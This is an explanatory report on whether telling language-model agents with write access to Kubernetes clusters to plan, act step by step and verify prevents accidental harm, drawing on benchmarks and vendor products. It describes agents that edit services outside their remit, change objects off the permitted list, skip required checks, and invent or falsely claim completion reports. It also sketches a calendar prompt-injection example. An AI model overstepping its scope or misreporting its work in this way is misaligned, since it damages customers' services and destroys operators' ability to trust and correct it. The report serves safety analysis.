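# Language-model agents with write access to production clusters: do planning, step-by-step execution and checking make them safe?

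## What does it mean to give a language model write access to a production cluster?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies that run online services now use agents to look after the computers behind those services. These computers usually form a cluster, a group run as one system, and a production cluster is one that serves real customers. Some of these agents can inspect the cluster and also have write access, which is permission to change it. They can restart programs, edit configuration, add capacity and delete resources.

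This report is concerned with accidental harm. An agent doing ordinary maintenance can change the wrong thing, or make a mistake in changing the right one, in a way that customers notice. A common safeguard is to give the model written instructions to make a plan, run one step at a time, and confirm that each change took effect. How much those instructions can achieve depends a good deal on how a cluster handles commands.

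### A web shop on Kubernetes

A small web shop might run three programs, one that shows the catalogue, one that holds customers' carts, and one that takes payment at the checkout. They run on a cluster of four rented machines. Kubernetes, which is open-source software, spreads the programs across the machines and keeps them running.

Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a pod, a wrapper around one or more containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run). Pods are disposable, and the shop's engineers rarely create one by hand. Instead, they write a deployment, an object that specifies the program and the number of copies, such as three pods of `checkout`. Deployments and similar objects are grouped into namespaces, which are named compartments of the cluster. The shop has `shop-prod` for the live site and `shop-staging` for testing. Both contain a deployment called `checkout`,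 which is allowed because names only have to be unique within a namespace. Engineers manage all of this with kubectl, a command-line tool that turns their commands into calls to the Kubernetes API.

A pod can also have a request and a limit for processor time and memory. The request is the amount Kubernetes reserves when it picks a machine for the pod; if no machine has that much unreserved, the pod waits. The limit is the most the pod may use. A program that hits its processor limit slows down. If it goes over its memory limit, the operating system kills it, and Kubernetes records the reason as "OOMKilled" (out of memory) and restarts it. If the limit is too low, this repeats until someone raises it.

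What happens after a command matters most for safety. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* explains this with a thermostat. Someone sets the desired temperature, and the thermostat turns equipment on or off to bring the room closer to it. In a cluster, the desired state is stored in an object, which the Kubernetes documentation calls a "record of intent". Loops called controllers compare that desired state with the cluster's current state and act on the difference.

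When a Kubernetes cluster accepts a command, the requested change may not have happened yet. Suppose an engineer types `kubectl scale deployment checkout --replicas=6 -n shop-prod` when the shop has three checkout pods. The API server, which receives requests to the cluster, stores the new number, and kubectl prints `deployment.apps/checkout scaled`, but the shop still has three checkout pods. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the API server only stores objects and notifies the components watching them; it does not decide what should run. A controller then creates three more pods, a scheduler assigns each to a machine, and the machine fetches the program and starts it. If the four machines have no room left, the new pods wait indefinitely, even though the command succeeded. Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview* says that controllers generally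 act on objects "asynchronously", after the cluster has stored them.

If an agent deletes one checkout pod, a controller replaces it and little changes. But if the agent edits the deployment, the controllers will keep restoring the new setting, even if it is wrong, until somebody changes it back.

### What operations staff do when the shop breaks

Operations teams usually work to a service-level objective, a numerical target for how well a service performs over some period. The shop's target is for checkout to answer 99.9% of requests correctly over thirty days. With steady traffic, that allows about 43 minutes of complete outage.

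When error rates climb, monitoring software alerts the engineer on call. *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent* (Samaddar, 2026) describes an engineer who wakes up, logs in, tries to work out what broke and why, and is still gathering context twenty minutes later. In Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the repair takes another ten minutes, as the engineer finds the right resource, clicks through confirmation dialogs, waits for the operation to complete and checks that it worked. These are illustrations, not measurements, and they come from a company that sells the remedy. Still, twenty minutes would use up nearly half of the shop's allowance for the month, so a team might understandably want something faster at 3 a.m. Staff generally try to restore service first, by restarting a program, going back to an earlier version or adding capacity, and look for the deeper cause afterwards.

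Much of the work is more routine than this. Microsoft also lists scaling for expected load, restarts during maintenance windows and tightening security settings across dozens of storage accounts.

### Once round the loop

An agent doing the on-call engineer's job has two parts, the model and the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the alert, its standing instructions (the prompt) and a list of the tools it may use.
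2. The model outputs a command, for example `kubectl get pods -n shop-prod`.
3. The harness runs the command with credentials that the shop has given it, or refuses to.
4. The harness adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces another command or a final report.

The model never touches the cluster directly. It knows about the shop only what arrives as text.

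*SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 90 simulated failures on live Kubernetes systems ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the industry's name for this work). Agents can query performance metrics, logs and traces of individual requests, and can run kubectl commands that change the cluster. Each agent submits a diagnosis and then a repair, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures, depending on the combination of agent and model. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, which included GPT-5.4. A failed repair is not necessarily harmful, but the agents had write access during the attempts that failed.

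For safety, the useful way to sort commands is by what it would take to reverse them. The Kubernetes API offers a different sorting. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini (2025), in *KubeIntellect*, which describes an agent meant to cover the whole API, divide its verbs into seven categories, among them reading, modifying, deleting, executing commands inside containers, and scaling or restarting. The two sortings do not line up very well, as some commands from the shop show:

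| Command | Effect in the shop | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods` | Lists the pods | Read |
| `kubectl scale deployment checkout --replicas=6` | Six copies where there were three | Reversible write, if someone noted the three |
| `kubectl delete pod` with one checkout pod's name | A controller creates a replacement | Reversible write in practice |
| `kubectl delete namespace shop-prod` | Removes every object in the live shop, often with the disks that hold its orders | Irreversible write without a backup |
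| `kubectl exec` with a database command that empties the orders table | Orders gone, every Kubernetes object unchanged | Irreversible write without a backup |

A "delete" can be a routine restart or can destroy the whole shop. `exec` is even harder to classify because its effect depends on the command that follows it, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini put it in the same category as fetching logs. "Reversible" describes only the state of the system. Setting checkout to zero copies takes seconds to reverse, but customers who could not pay in the meantime may have gone elsewhere.

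### Three places for a rule

Suppose the shop's owner wants a rule that the agent must never delete anything in `shop-prod`. She can put the rule in the prompt, in the harness or in the platform's permissions.

A prompt-based control is a sentence in the prompt, such as "be careful with the payment system on Fridays". It takes little effort to add and can express almost anything, but it works only if the model follows it.

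When the rule is in the harness, software checks each command against it before the command runs. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes such a system for the company's Azure SRE Agent. An administrator writes patterns under "allow", "ask" or "deny", and a deny pattern on `kubectl delete *` blocks matching commands whatever the model outputs. The limit applies only to commands the patterns cover. A pattern written for shell commands also applies to the kubectl and Azure command tools, but Python scripts need a separate rule. The harness usually handles human approval too, by pausing before the command runs. An "ask" rule causes this pause in one of the product's modes, but in the other, Autonomous, the harness approves the command itself.

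The third place is the account the harness uses. If that account isn't allowed to delete resources in `shop-prod`, Kubernetes rejects the request, whether it came from kubectl or from a script. But permissions don't separate good edits from bad ones, so an account that is allowed to edit `checkout` can still make a bad edit to it.

Owners can use several of these at once, and sometimes they need to. Robusta's *RBAC*, a guide to restricting an open-source agent called HolmesGPT, uses the platform's permissions to enforce a limit to certain namespaces, then has the administrator describe the same limit in the prompt to inform the agent. When Kubernetes refuses a request, its error message identifies what was rejected but doesn't list what is allowed. Without the extra text in the prompt, the agent may keep retrying the forbidden query or mistake the refusals for a broken cluster.

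### Three unintended changes

An unintended change is a change to the wrong object, a change broader than requested, or an unrequested harmful side effect. Each could happen at the shop in an ordinary week.

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to switch off the staging checkout overnight. The agent runs `kubectl scale deployment checkout --replicas=0` without specifying a namespace, so kubectl uses the one in its current settings, `shop-prod`, and the live checkout shuts down. The agent has changed the wrong object, but the confirmation, `deployment.apps/checkout scaled`, is the same as it would have been for the staging checkout.

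The next day someone asks the agent to restart the live checkout. The agent runs `kubectl rollout restart deployment -n shop-prod`. The namespace is right this time, but the command omits the deployment's name, so it restarts every deployment in the namespace. The catalogue comes back unharmed, but the cart program kept its carts in memory, so every customer's cart is now empty. Engineers call the extent of a mistake's effects on systems and users its blast radius. Here, omitting the name increased it from one program to three.

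The side effect is harder to foresee. The owner asks the agent to cut costs, and it lowers checkout's processor limit to a figure still well above the service's average daily use. It has picked the right deployment and made the change she wanted, and the new pods start up healthy. But when traffic peaks at eight in the evening, checkout hits the limit and payments begin to time out. In *Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*, written for the monitoring company Datadog, Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan explain that a processor limit can look reasonable in isolation and still be unsafe for a service that regularly peaks above it.

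### What the products allow by default

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added write actions to its DevOps Agent (since renamed AWS Ops Agent) on 25 August 2026. According to AWS's *What's new*, read-only actions are available by default, but actions that create or modify resources are off until the customer enables them. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes the set-up, in which an administrator registers a role for the agent and then switches the feature on. Every write still needs an operator's approval, and its temporary credentials cover only the approved operation. The agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves. In Takayama's trial, AWS's list of supported operations did not allow a repair to a firewall rule, but a repair to a network route succeeded after a click on "Approve". According to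 AWS, each proposal names the operation, the target and the rollback steps.

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's equivalent, leaves more to the customer's settings. It starts with read access, and the customer must explicitly grant it write roles. A separate setting, described in Microsoft's *Run modes*, determines whether it needs approval before acting. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for approval; in Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. Review is the general default, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents on the same page. In an earlier version of the page, incident plans defaulted to Review. A customer who grants write access and keeps the current default therefore gets an agent that changes production during an incident without approval.

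The product blocks delete commands, but Microsoft describes that block when discussing the Azure command-line tool. Its sample policy for kubectl has the administrator deny deletion manually, so teams using Kubernetes would be unwise to assume the built-in block covers it. Microsoft reports that more than 1,300 of these agents run in its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents, but these figures don't show how often the agents make unintended changes.

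Other suppliers start with tighter limits. Google Cloud's Gemini Cloud Assist needs a user's explicit consent before making any state change the user requests in chat, and its background version can read only telemetry and logs by default. HolmesGPT also starts with read-only permissions, and write commands need a separate add-on. *Kubernetes Remediation (MCP)* tells administrators to configure that add-on with a list of allowed commands.

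Datadog's *Bits Remediation* offers three levels of autonomy. The agent can give the engineer a command to copy, offer a button to approve an action, or act by itself where an administrator's "Allow" rule covers both the action and its target. The third level is still in preview. In Hsiao and colleagues' example, a team lets the agent raise a checkout service's memory limits by itself in staging but requires approval in production. Once a team has approved the same kind of fix several times, the product suggests making it automatic. Microsoft similarly advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch whatever they consistently approve to Autonomous. Both companies treat human approval as temporary, at least for familiar fixes.

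## What happened when an agent was told to plan, go one step at a time and double-check?

In July 2024, researchers at Nanjing University and Microsoft gave GPT-4 Turbo full access to a Kubernetes cluster. Their prompt told it to plan first, go one step at a time and confirm the effects of its actions. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt and a log of the agents' failures, so readers can compare each instruction with the mistakes it should have prevented.

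The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, on a cluster that ran on a single machine and had no real customers. Its failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would do. The log is still useful because companies still rely on the same three instructions.

### Three agents and a sock shop

The cluster ran Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop that researchers often use as a test system. Sock Shop is made up of many small programs, and each had its own lower-level agent. One agent looked after Catalogue, which lists the socks, and another looked after Front-end, which serves the web pages. A manager agent above them split each task into parts, handed the parts to the lower-level agents and collected their reports. Zhang and colleagues tested the lower-level agents by themselves and then as a managed group.

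The researchers sorted the work into five levels of autonomy. The first two cover ordinary operating tasks in which the agent is told what to do. At level three the agent has to notice that something is wrong, at level four find the cause, and at level five repair the fault. To test the upper levels, they made the shop's pods fail, overloaded the processor and increased the traffic. They ran each task three times and scored the results by hand.

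The prompt required the agent to write out a plan before starting a task, carry it out one step at a time, confirm that each action had the intended effect, and wait for a while after making a change. Kubernetes accepts a command before carrying it out, so an agent that checks too soon sees the old state and may conclude that its change failed or mistake the old pods for the new ones.

The agents also had a good deal of help from the 2024 prompts, which included hand-written details about Sock Shop, such as how its monitoring was set up and which label selects the catalogue's pods, according to a later paper from the same group, *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). But the agents had access to the whole cluster, and every rule was only an instruction in the prompt, including the one that restricted the Catalogue agent to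 the catalogue.

### What the agents managed

On the two easier levels, the agents completed 100% and 87% of the tasks. The injected faults were much harder for them:

| Task | One agent, one service | Manager with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Find the root cause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair it | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that their system had made significant progress towards level three, the level at which an agent notices problems. That seems fair, because the system repaired a quarter of the faults it met, which isn't enough for it to look after a shop unaided.

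The repair rate is also a bit hard to interpret, because the log includes a repair that worked by accident. That still happens with newer models. In the SREGym benchmark, Clark and colleagues found that agents repaired 22–62% of faults after an incorrect initial diagnosis. In some cases the agent noticed that the fault was still there, dropped its first theory and tried another, which is what the instruction to confirm effects should produce. In others it recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. This is less reassuring, since an agent that doesn't know why its change worked is unlikely to know what else the change did.

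### The failures, instruction by instruction

In the worst case in the log, an agent's fix introduced a new fault that the agent could not reverse in its two remaining rounds. In another run, an agent edited the configuration of a service it wasn't managing. In a third, an agent cut the processor limits so far that the pods stopped working.

It is hard to see how planning would have prevented these. A plan lists the steps an agent intends to take, and "lower the processor limit" looks perfectly sensible in a list. As with the web shop's checkout, the danger was in the number, which a plan only helps with if the agent looks up the pods' usage first. The edit to another service could also have been a step in a plan. Someone reviewing the plan might have objected, but the study had no reviewer. (Permissions that covered only the agent's own service would have blocked the edit.)

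Going one step at a time should help because the agent can see the damage from one change before making another. That limits how far a mistake spreads, but a single edit to a deployment is enough to stop a service. Noticing a bad change early also helps much less if the agent can't undo it. When the agent's fix introduced a new fault, it had further chances to react but no way to undo the fix.

The remaining failures have more to do with checking. An agent skipped the confirmation required by its prompt and treated a task as complete. Agents also wrote out changes that they never applied to the cluster, and they invented some reports.

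A check for these failures needs a postcondition, a statement about the system that must be true if the action worked. If an agent means to raise the catalogue to three copies, the postcondition might be that three catalogue pods are running and ready. An unapplied change fails that test because the cluster still has the old number of pods. Verification after action means reading the system's state after a change to test the postcondition. It would very probably have caught the unapplied change if the agent had done it.

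Invented reports are a bigger problem when one agent manages others. The manager learns about the other agents' work from text, so it may base its next decision on a false report. Telling the manager to confirm that a task is finished doesn't help much if it rereads the report instead of getting current data from the cluster.

The log records two different problems. The agent skipped a check it had been told to make, and the obvious remedy is software that runs the check whether or not the model does. The pods could still have starved if the agent had planned, taken one step and waited as instructed, though following those instructions better might have shortened the outage.

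Stronger models still have these problems. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,948 failures in 3,000 runs with recent models. In 448 of these failures, the agent changed something outside the permitted list, and in 756 it declared the job done while the service was still unhealthy.

### Why the study can't say whether the instructions helped

The log records only the mistakes that got through, so it doesn't prove that the instructions don't work. If the plan stopped an agent from deleting a deployment, or a check led it to correct a bad setting, the run may have counted as a success, and nobody knows how many such runs there were.

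All the results come from agents with the full set of instructions, so we can't tell from them how much each instruction contributed. Finding out would have required an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. The researchers would have run the same faults with the planning instruction deleted from the prompt, then with the checking instruction deleted, and so on. Their purpose instead was to test whether language models could manage a system at all.

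The small number of trials is also a problem. If the repair rates of 0.25 and 0.42 came from twelve attempts each, for example, the difference would be three repairs against five. A gap at least that large would turn up about two times in three even if the two arrangements were equally good. Rare harms are even harder to measure. If an agent makes an unintended change in one run out of twenty, three repetitions of a task will include no such change 86% of the time.

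The scores also don't record how often an agent damaged something else while working on the fault. They cover only whether the agents detected, explained and repaired the fault, so an agent that repaired the catalogue and broke the front end could score better than one that did nothing. This is probably the most serious gap for a question about accidental harm, since more runs with the same scoring would not fill it.

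### The comparison that would tell

The basic experiment uses eight prompts, one for each combination of the three instructions, from none to all three. The same agent receives each prompt on an identical copy of a cluster, with the same faults and permissions. Each instruction appears in half of the runs, so every run helps to measure the effect of all three. Testing combinations also matters because one instruction may depend on another. For example, checking might only be useful when the agent goes slowly enough to act on what it finds.

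*Mind the GAP* (2026), whose tests are not about clusters, uses the same base prompt in every run and varies only a few sentences at the end. One version adds nothing, another tells the model to verify that an action is authorised before calling any tool, and a third encourages it to use tools freely. The third version is useful because it tests whether the model holds back even when the prompt encourages it to act.

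However, a current model may plan and check without being told to, in which case removing the instruction would change nothing, even if planning and checking were very valuable. The experimenters would therefore have to record what the agent did in each run, including whether it wrote a plan and read the cluster's state after each change. Otherwise a null result could mean that the instruction is useless, that the agent ignored it, or that the agent didn't need it.

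*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template for measuring side effects. The researchers built 69 families of operations tasks and worded the request in each family 32 different ways, for 2,208 requests in all, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. For every task, they listed which objects the agent should change and which it must leave alone. Software then compared the state before and after the run and counted changes that hit the wrong target or were too broad. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent made the intended changes and no others.

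This method detected large effects of wording. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the request named its target exactly, but only 8.6% were when the description of the target was vaguest. Agents were almost as likely to go ahead when the wording placed the same operation on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it placed it on a contained one (65.5%). However, the experiment varied the request and did not test the safety rules. The Kubernetes commands also went to a simulation, so they could not starve real pods of resources.

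Their results also show why the experimenters must count completed work as well as harm. Of the five combinations of agent and model, the one using DeepSeek-v4 acted most often, so it had both the most safe successes (36.8% of its runs) and the most runs with a wrong or excessive change (46.3%). An instruction that made an agent avoid making changes would reduce the unintended ones but leave the shop broken.

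A comparison of the state before and after can miss temporary damage. If an agent restarts the wrong service, everything may look normal ten minutes later, though customers saw errors in between. *NetArena* (2025) checks for one kind of temporary damage by monitoring whether an agent's troubleshooting commands cut working connections in a Kubernetes cluster. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) run the same schedule of faults with an agent and with nobody intervening, then measure how much traffic failed or was slow with the agent as a percentage of the figure without it. With the model Kimi K2.5, four of their methods left users with roughly a quarter to a half more degraded traffic than having no agent. The Sock Shop study lacks this kind of measurement, which any trial of safety instructions would need.

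An experiment that tests one wording of each instruction on one model could also report a large effect that comes mostly from the wording. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) tested what models do when a command times out and may already have taken effect. A safe retry reuses the original request's key, so the server can recognise the repeat and not do the work twice. When the prompt described an extra key as a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Alternative key string", it did so in 39 of 40. Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, got all 40 right.

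Finally, the experiment has to be big enough. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested whether an agent does better with access to reports on past incidents. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with a fifth of the score for not making anything worse. For one fault, a processor limit set too low, three runs suggested a gain of 0.17. With twenty runs on each side the gain was 0.091, and with forty there was a loss of 0.031. Across their scenarios, the three-run estimates overstated the effects about threefold. They now use twenty runs per condition for each fault, and forty for small effects. They also wrote down beforehand which results would lead to which decision, so that they couldn't reinterpret the results as a success afterwards.

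### Has anyone run it?

Odmark and colleagues complain that research on Kubernetes agents has produced many demonstrations but few controlled comparisons. At the end of 2026, there still appears to be no published study that ran an agent on a live cluster with and without prompt instructions to plan, go one step at a time and double-check, and counted the unintended changes.

The 2025 follow-up by Yu and colleagues did not test the safety instructions, though it was the most natural candidate for such a test. It reused the code and operating tasks from the Sock Shop study with the newer models GPT-4o and o1. Yu and colleagues removed the details specific to Sock Shop from the prompts to see whether agents could learn them by exploring, and found that performance improved as the agents accumulated knowledge.

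Some later experiments on clusters compare whole systems. *MicroRemed* (2025) compares an agent that writes its entire repair in one pass with a group of agents that can try a repair, look at the result and revise it a limited number of times. This is close to a test of going step by step with feedback, but the second system also has several agents and gathers information differently, so a difference in results could have more than one cause. The ten methods in *SRE-Marathon* differ in even more ways. Fu and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions for a given task.

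Other studies isolate a safeguard, but it is enforced by software. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a test on a Kubernetes cluster with 30 pods and five kinds of fault. The same model, with the same prompt template, either executes its repairs directly, chooses from a fixed set of action types, or chooses from that set and has each action tried in a sandbox first. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) is a proper ablation of checking, in a simulated set of tools. It compares an agent that retries straight after an error with one that checks the postcondition and never retries, and with one that checks before deciding whether to retry. Both designs can show how much a check helps when it happens every time, but telling an agent to check in a prompt doesn't guarantee that it will.

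The closest evidence on whether such instructions help comes from outside operations work. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compares agents with and without explicit safety reminders across generated scenarios. The reminders reduced unsafe behaviour for most models and most types of risk, but the effect was uneven, and most models showed limited improvement in the category the benchmark calls robustness. This is only a weak reason to expect that the instructions in the Sock Shop prompt did some good, because a general reminder to be careful is different from a procedure to follow, and the scenarios did not involve clusters with controllers that keep acting after a command returns.

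Cost is unlikely to prevent this experiment. Testing every combination of ten faults and eight prompts twenty times would take 1,600 runs. Each instruction would be present in 800 of them and absent from the other 800. If an instruction halved the rate of unintended changes from 5% to 2.5%, there would be about 20 incidents with it and 40 without it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Odmark and colleagues' runs each cost between 50 cents and a dollar and took about five minutes. At those rates, the experiment would cost $800 to $1,600 for one model and occupy a single test cluster for less than a week.

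## Does planning before acting prevent harmful changes?

In plan-then-execute, an agent writes out the steps of a task before running any of them. Which mistakes this prevents depends on how the plan is used. The model may treat it as notes and revise it at any time, the harness may require the agent to follow it, or software or a person may inspect it before anything runs.

### Three things called a plan

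Suppose six copies of the web shop's checkout are still running after a weekend sale, and the owner asks the agent to return the checkout to its normal size.

With a free-text plan, the model uses the owner's request and whatever it has read so far to write a few sentences, such as "Look at the traffic. Scale checkout down to three copies. Confirm that payments still work." The harness includes the plan in each later prompt. This may keep the agent from skipping the last step, but nothing forces its next command to match the plan.

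With a fixed plan, the model writes a list of commands based on the request alone, or on the request plus material the owner trusts. The list may include blanks to fill in later. The harness stores the list and refuses to run any command that isn't on it. This prevents improvised changes, such as restarting the cart program halfway through the job. It doesn't catch mistakes in the list itself, so if the list names the wrong deployment, the harness will still scale it down.

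A structured plan is a record with named fields, such as the operation (scale), the namespace (`shop-prod`), the target (`checkout`), the current number of copies (six) and the new number (three). The model can use everything it has read to write the plan. Software can then reject it if the namespace is wrong or the number falls outside an allowed range, and a person can reject it for any reason. Inspection can stop errors that are visible in the fields, but the fields alone don't show whether three copies are enough for Monday's traffic.

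An owner can inspect the plan and also prevent the model from revising it after approval. Inspection is worth little without that restriction, because the model could then run a plan that nobody approved.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues let a language model write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model and only adds text for it to use on later turns, such as a list of steps, a note on progress or a new plan after a surprise. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a model with one or two worked examples in its prompt beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this performance to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, not to the mixing of reasoning with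 action. If that's right, the early results provide little evidence about the value of planning.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, later replaced the popular prompt "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to devise a plan and then carry it out. They sorted GPT-3's mistakes on 100 school maths problems. Missing steps affected 12% of the problems with the old prompt, 10% with the new one, and 7% when the prompt also told the model to pick out the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results. Misunderstandings of the problem hardly changed, at 27% with the old prompt and 26% and 27% with the new ones. This is unsurprising, since writing a list makes it easier to notice a gap but doesn't correct a misreading. At the shop, an agent that wrote a plan might remember to test payments after scaling down, but it still wouldn't know that the owner's "normal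 size" was four copies.

An agent may also write a good plan and not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary loop. The models could see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. The tasks were web browsing, fixing software bugs and doing chores in the ALFWorld benchmark. Software then checked whether every step of the plan had happened in the stated order. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Pass rates were lower for long plans. When plans had more than ten steps, no model passed more than about a third of its runs on any benchmark.

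A run fails that test if the agent skips one step, but it can pass with any number of extra actions between the steps. Extra actions probably matter more than skipped steps for accidental harm. An agent could carry out the whole plan in order, restart the cart program along the way, and still pass.

An agent should sometimes depart from its plan, for example if it planned to scale down checkout but finds heavy traffic there. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether following a plan improves results, using 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight versions of the plan. The paper calls a plan in the prompt "only advisory". Still, agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan (find the bug, reproduce it, patch it, test the patch) than with no plan, and a reminder every five steps improved both compliance and results. Agents did worse with a poor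 plan than with none. Adding sensible steps could also lower the success rate, particularly when they didn't fit the way the model usually worked.

This moderately supports telling agents to plan, but a procedure that suits one model may limit a later one. Liu and colleagues also measured whether bugs were fixed, not whether the changes had side effects, and a coding agent that breaks something in a test copy of a program can edit it again.

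### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

A harness can enforce the plan. When Oota and colleagues did this, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on the software bugs. The larger gain is unlikely to carry over to a production cluster, because the method that did best on ALFWorld carries out several candidate plans separately and keeps the best run. On a live shop, the rejected runs would affect customers too.

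Much of the interest in fixed plans comes from security. A prompt injection is text hidden in something the model reads, which the model mistakes for an instruction. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant whose user asks it to email today's schedule to his boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to one call that reads it and another that sends an email to the boss's address, with the body to be filled in later. A malicious instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, because the plan has already fixed both. It can still alter the body of the email, because the plan left that open.

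A fixed plan should work the same way against text that misleads by accident. Suppose one of the shop's logs contains a two-year-old message that advises anyone who sees the error to delete the orders cache, which has since become the only copy of some data. If the harness fixed the plan before the agent read the log, it will block the deletion. But each blank in the plan weakens this protection. A step such as `kubectl scale deployment ____ --replicas=____` rules out deletion but lets a misleading log determine which deployment the agent scales down and by how much.

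*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds a check to this arrangement, in which software compares the finished plan with a fixed security policy before any step runs. Nobody may change the plan after that. In effect, this combines a fixed plan with a structured one.

Committing to a plan before acting makes an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to commit to a short list of commands when each choice depends on the result of the last. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at a result and decide whether it needs another query. Repairing a cluster nearly always requires such decisions. In the SREGym benchmark, Clark and colleagues found that agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands, on average, before their first change. An agent that had to commit to a plan before running those commands couldn't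 know which deployment to repair.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent investigate with read-only access, then lock the plan just before the first change. But by then the agent has read the logs, and anything misleading in them may already have shaped the plan. The harness can protect only against text the agent reads during the repair. Fixed plans suit routine jobs much better, such as scheduled restarts or extra capacity for a known sale, because people know the steps in advance.

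### What a reviewer can see

People can also inspect plans, but what they approve may not be what runs. In the user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants worked with agents on simulated everyday tasks such as currency transactions. They first edited a step-by-step plan, and the model then turned each step into an action. This means a person approves a written step before the model chooses the details. An engineer who approves "lower checkout's processor limit" hasn't approved a specific limit, and in the Sock Shop study the value of that limit caused the damage.

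A plan submitted for review should state the exact operation, target and values. The reviewer still has to judge whether the operation is appropriate for the fault.

### A correct diagnosis with the wrong repair

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested whether repair is easy once an agent knows the cause of a failure. They used R2Act, a collection of 302 incidents from Online Boutique, another demonstration shop on Kubernetes. They injected eight kinds of fault into six of the shop's services and recorded logs, events, performance metrics and the state of the cluster before, during and after each fault. Each model received the record of an incident and had to name the faulty service, the type of fault and a repair. The repair had to be a structured plan with an operation, a target and any other field the operation needs, such as a new memory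 limit. The researchers had listed the valid repairs for every incident.

The strongest results came from five models that also had retrieved reference material in their prompts. They named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of its repairs were invalid, depending on the model. Without the retrieved material, 59.1% to 75.3% of such repairs were invalid.

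The averages hide a sharp split between faults:

| Fault | Valid repairs, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | 100% |
| Failed pod | 92–100% |
| Network delay | 92–100% |
| Memory pressure | 29–65% |
| Web requests returning errors | 15–75% |
| Web requests cut off | 33–100% |
| Name lookup (DNS) faults, two kinds | 0% |

The models did well when a standard routine, such as restarting the service or adding copies of it, could fix the fault, but badly when the repair depended on how the particular system was set up. For example, restarting a service that can't look up another service's address doesn't help, because the fault is in the lookup. The plans also often didn't specify which connection needed repair.

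The overall figures probably make the models look worse than they are. Every model scored zero on the two DNS categories, which make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and this suggests that the required answer may have been too narrow. Without those incidents, the models' valid share would be roughly 54% to 88%. The "correct diagnosis" is also quite coarse, since it gives only the name of a service and a type of fault. When Qi and colleagues gave perfect diagnoses to a simple lookup rule that picks one repair for each type of fault, only 59.9% of its repairs were valid, about the same as the best model's overall share. The diagnosis evidently doesn't contain enough information to determine the repair.

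R2Act also replayed one model's plans on a live cluster, and all 146 of its valid plans restored the service. But a replay counted as a recovery only if the plan was on the valid list, so the result can't show how many unlisted repairs would also have worked. Clark and colleagues have a more basic objection to benchmarks like R2Act, which creates its faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms such as dropped connections without any underlying defect. They argue that the only true remedy for such a fault is to switch the tool off.

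I would be cautious about the exact percentages, then, but the split between routine and system-specific repairs is believable.

An invalid repair isn't always harmful. Restarting a service that has a lookup fault may only waste time, but at the web shop it could empty every customer's cart.

Of the invalid plans, 67.9% used the wrong operation, 29.7% had a plausible operation but broke the rules for the plan's structure, and only 1.3% had the wrong target. Software that checks the fields could catch many of the plans with structural errors. But a plan with the wrong operation can still be well formed, and rejecting it takes a reviewer who knows what the repair should be.

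### Planning around the wrong fault

R2Act's models answered from a recording, whereas SREGym's agents could try another repair if the first one failed. Clark and colleagues found that SREGym's agents repaired 68–89% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly, compared with 22–62% of the others. A correct diagnosis clearly helps, but the agents still left between a tenth and a third of the correctly diagnosed failures unrepaired.

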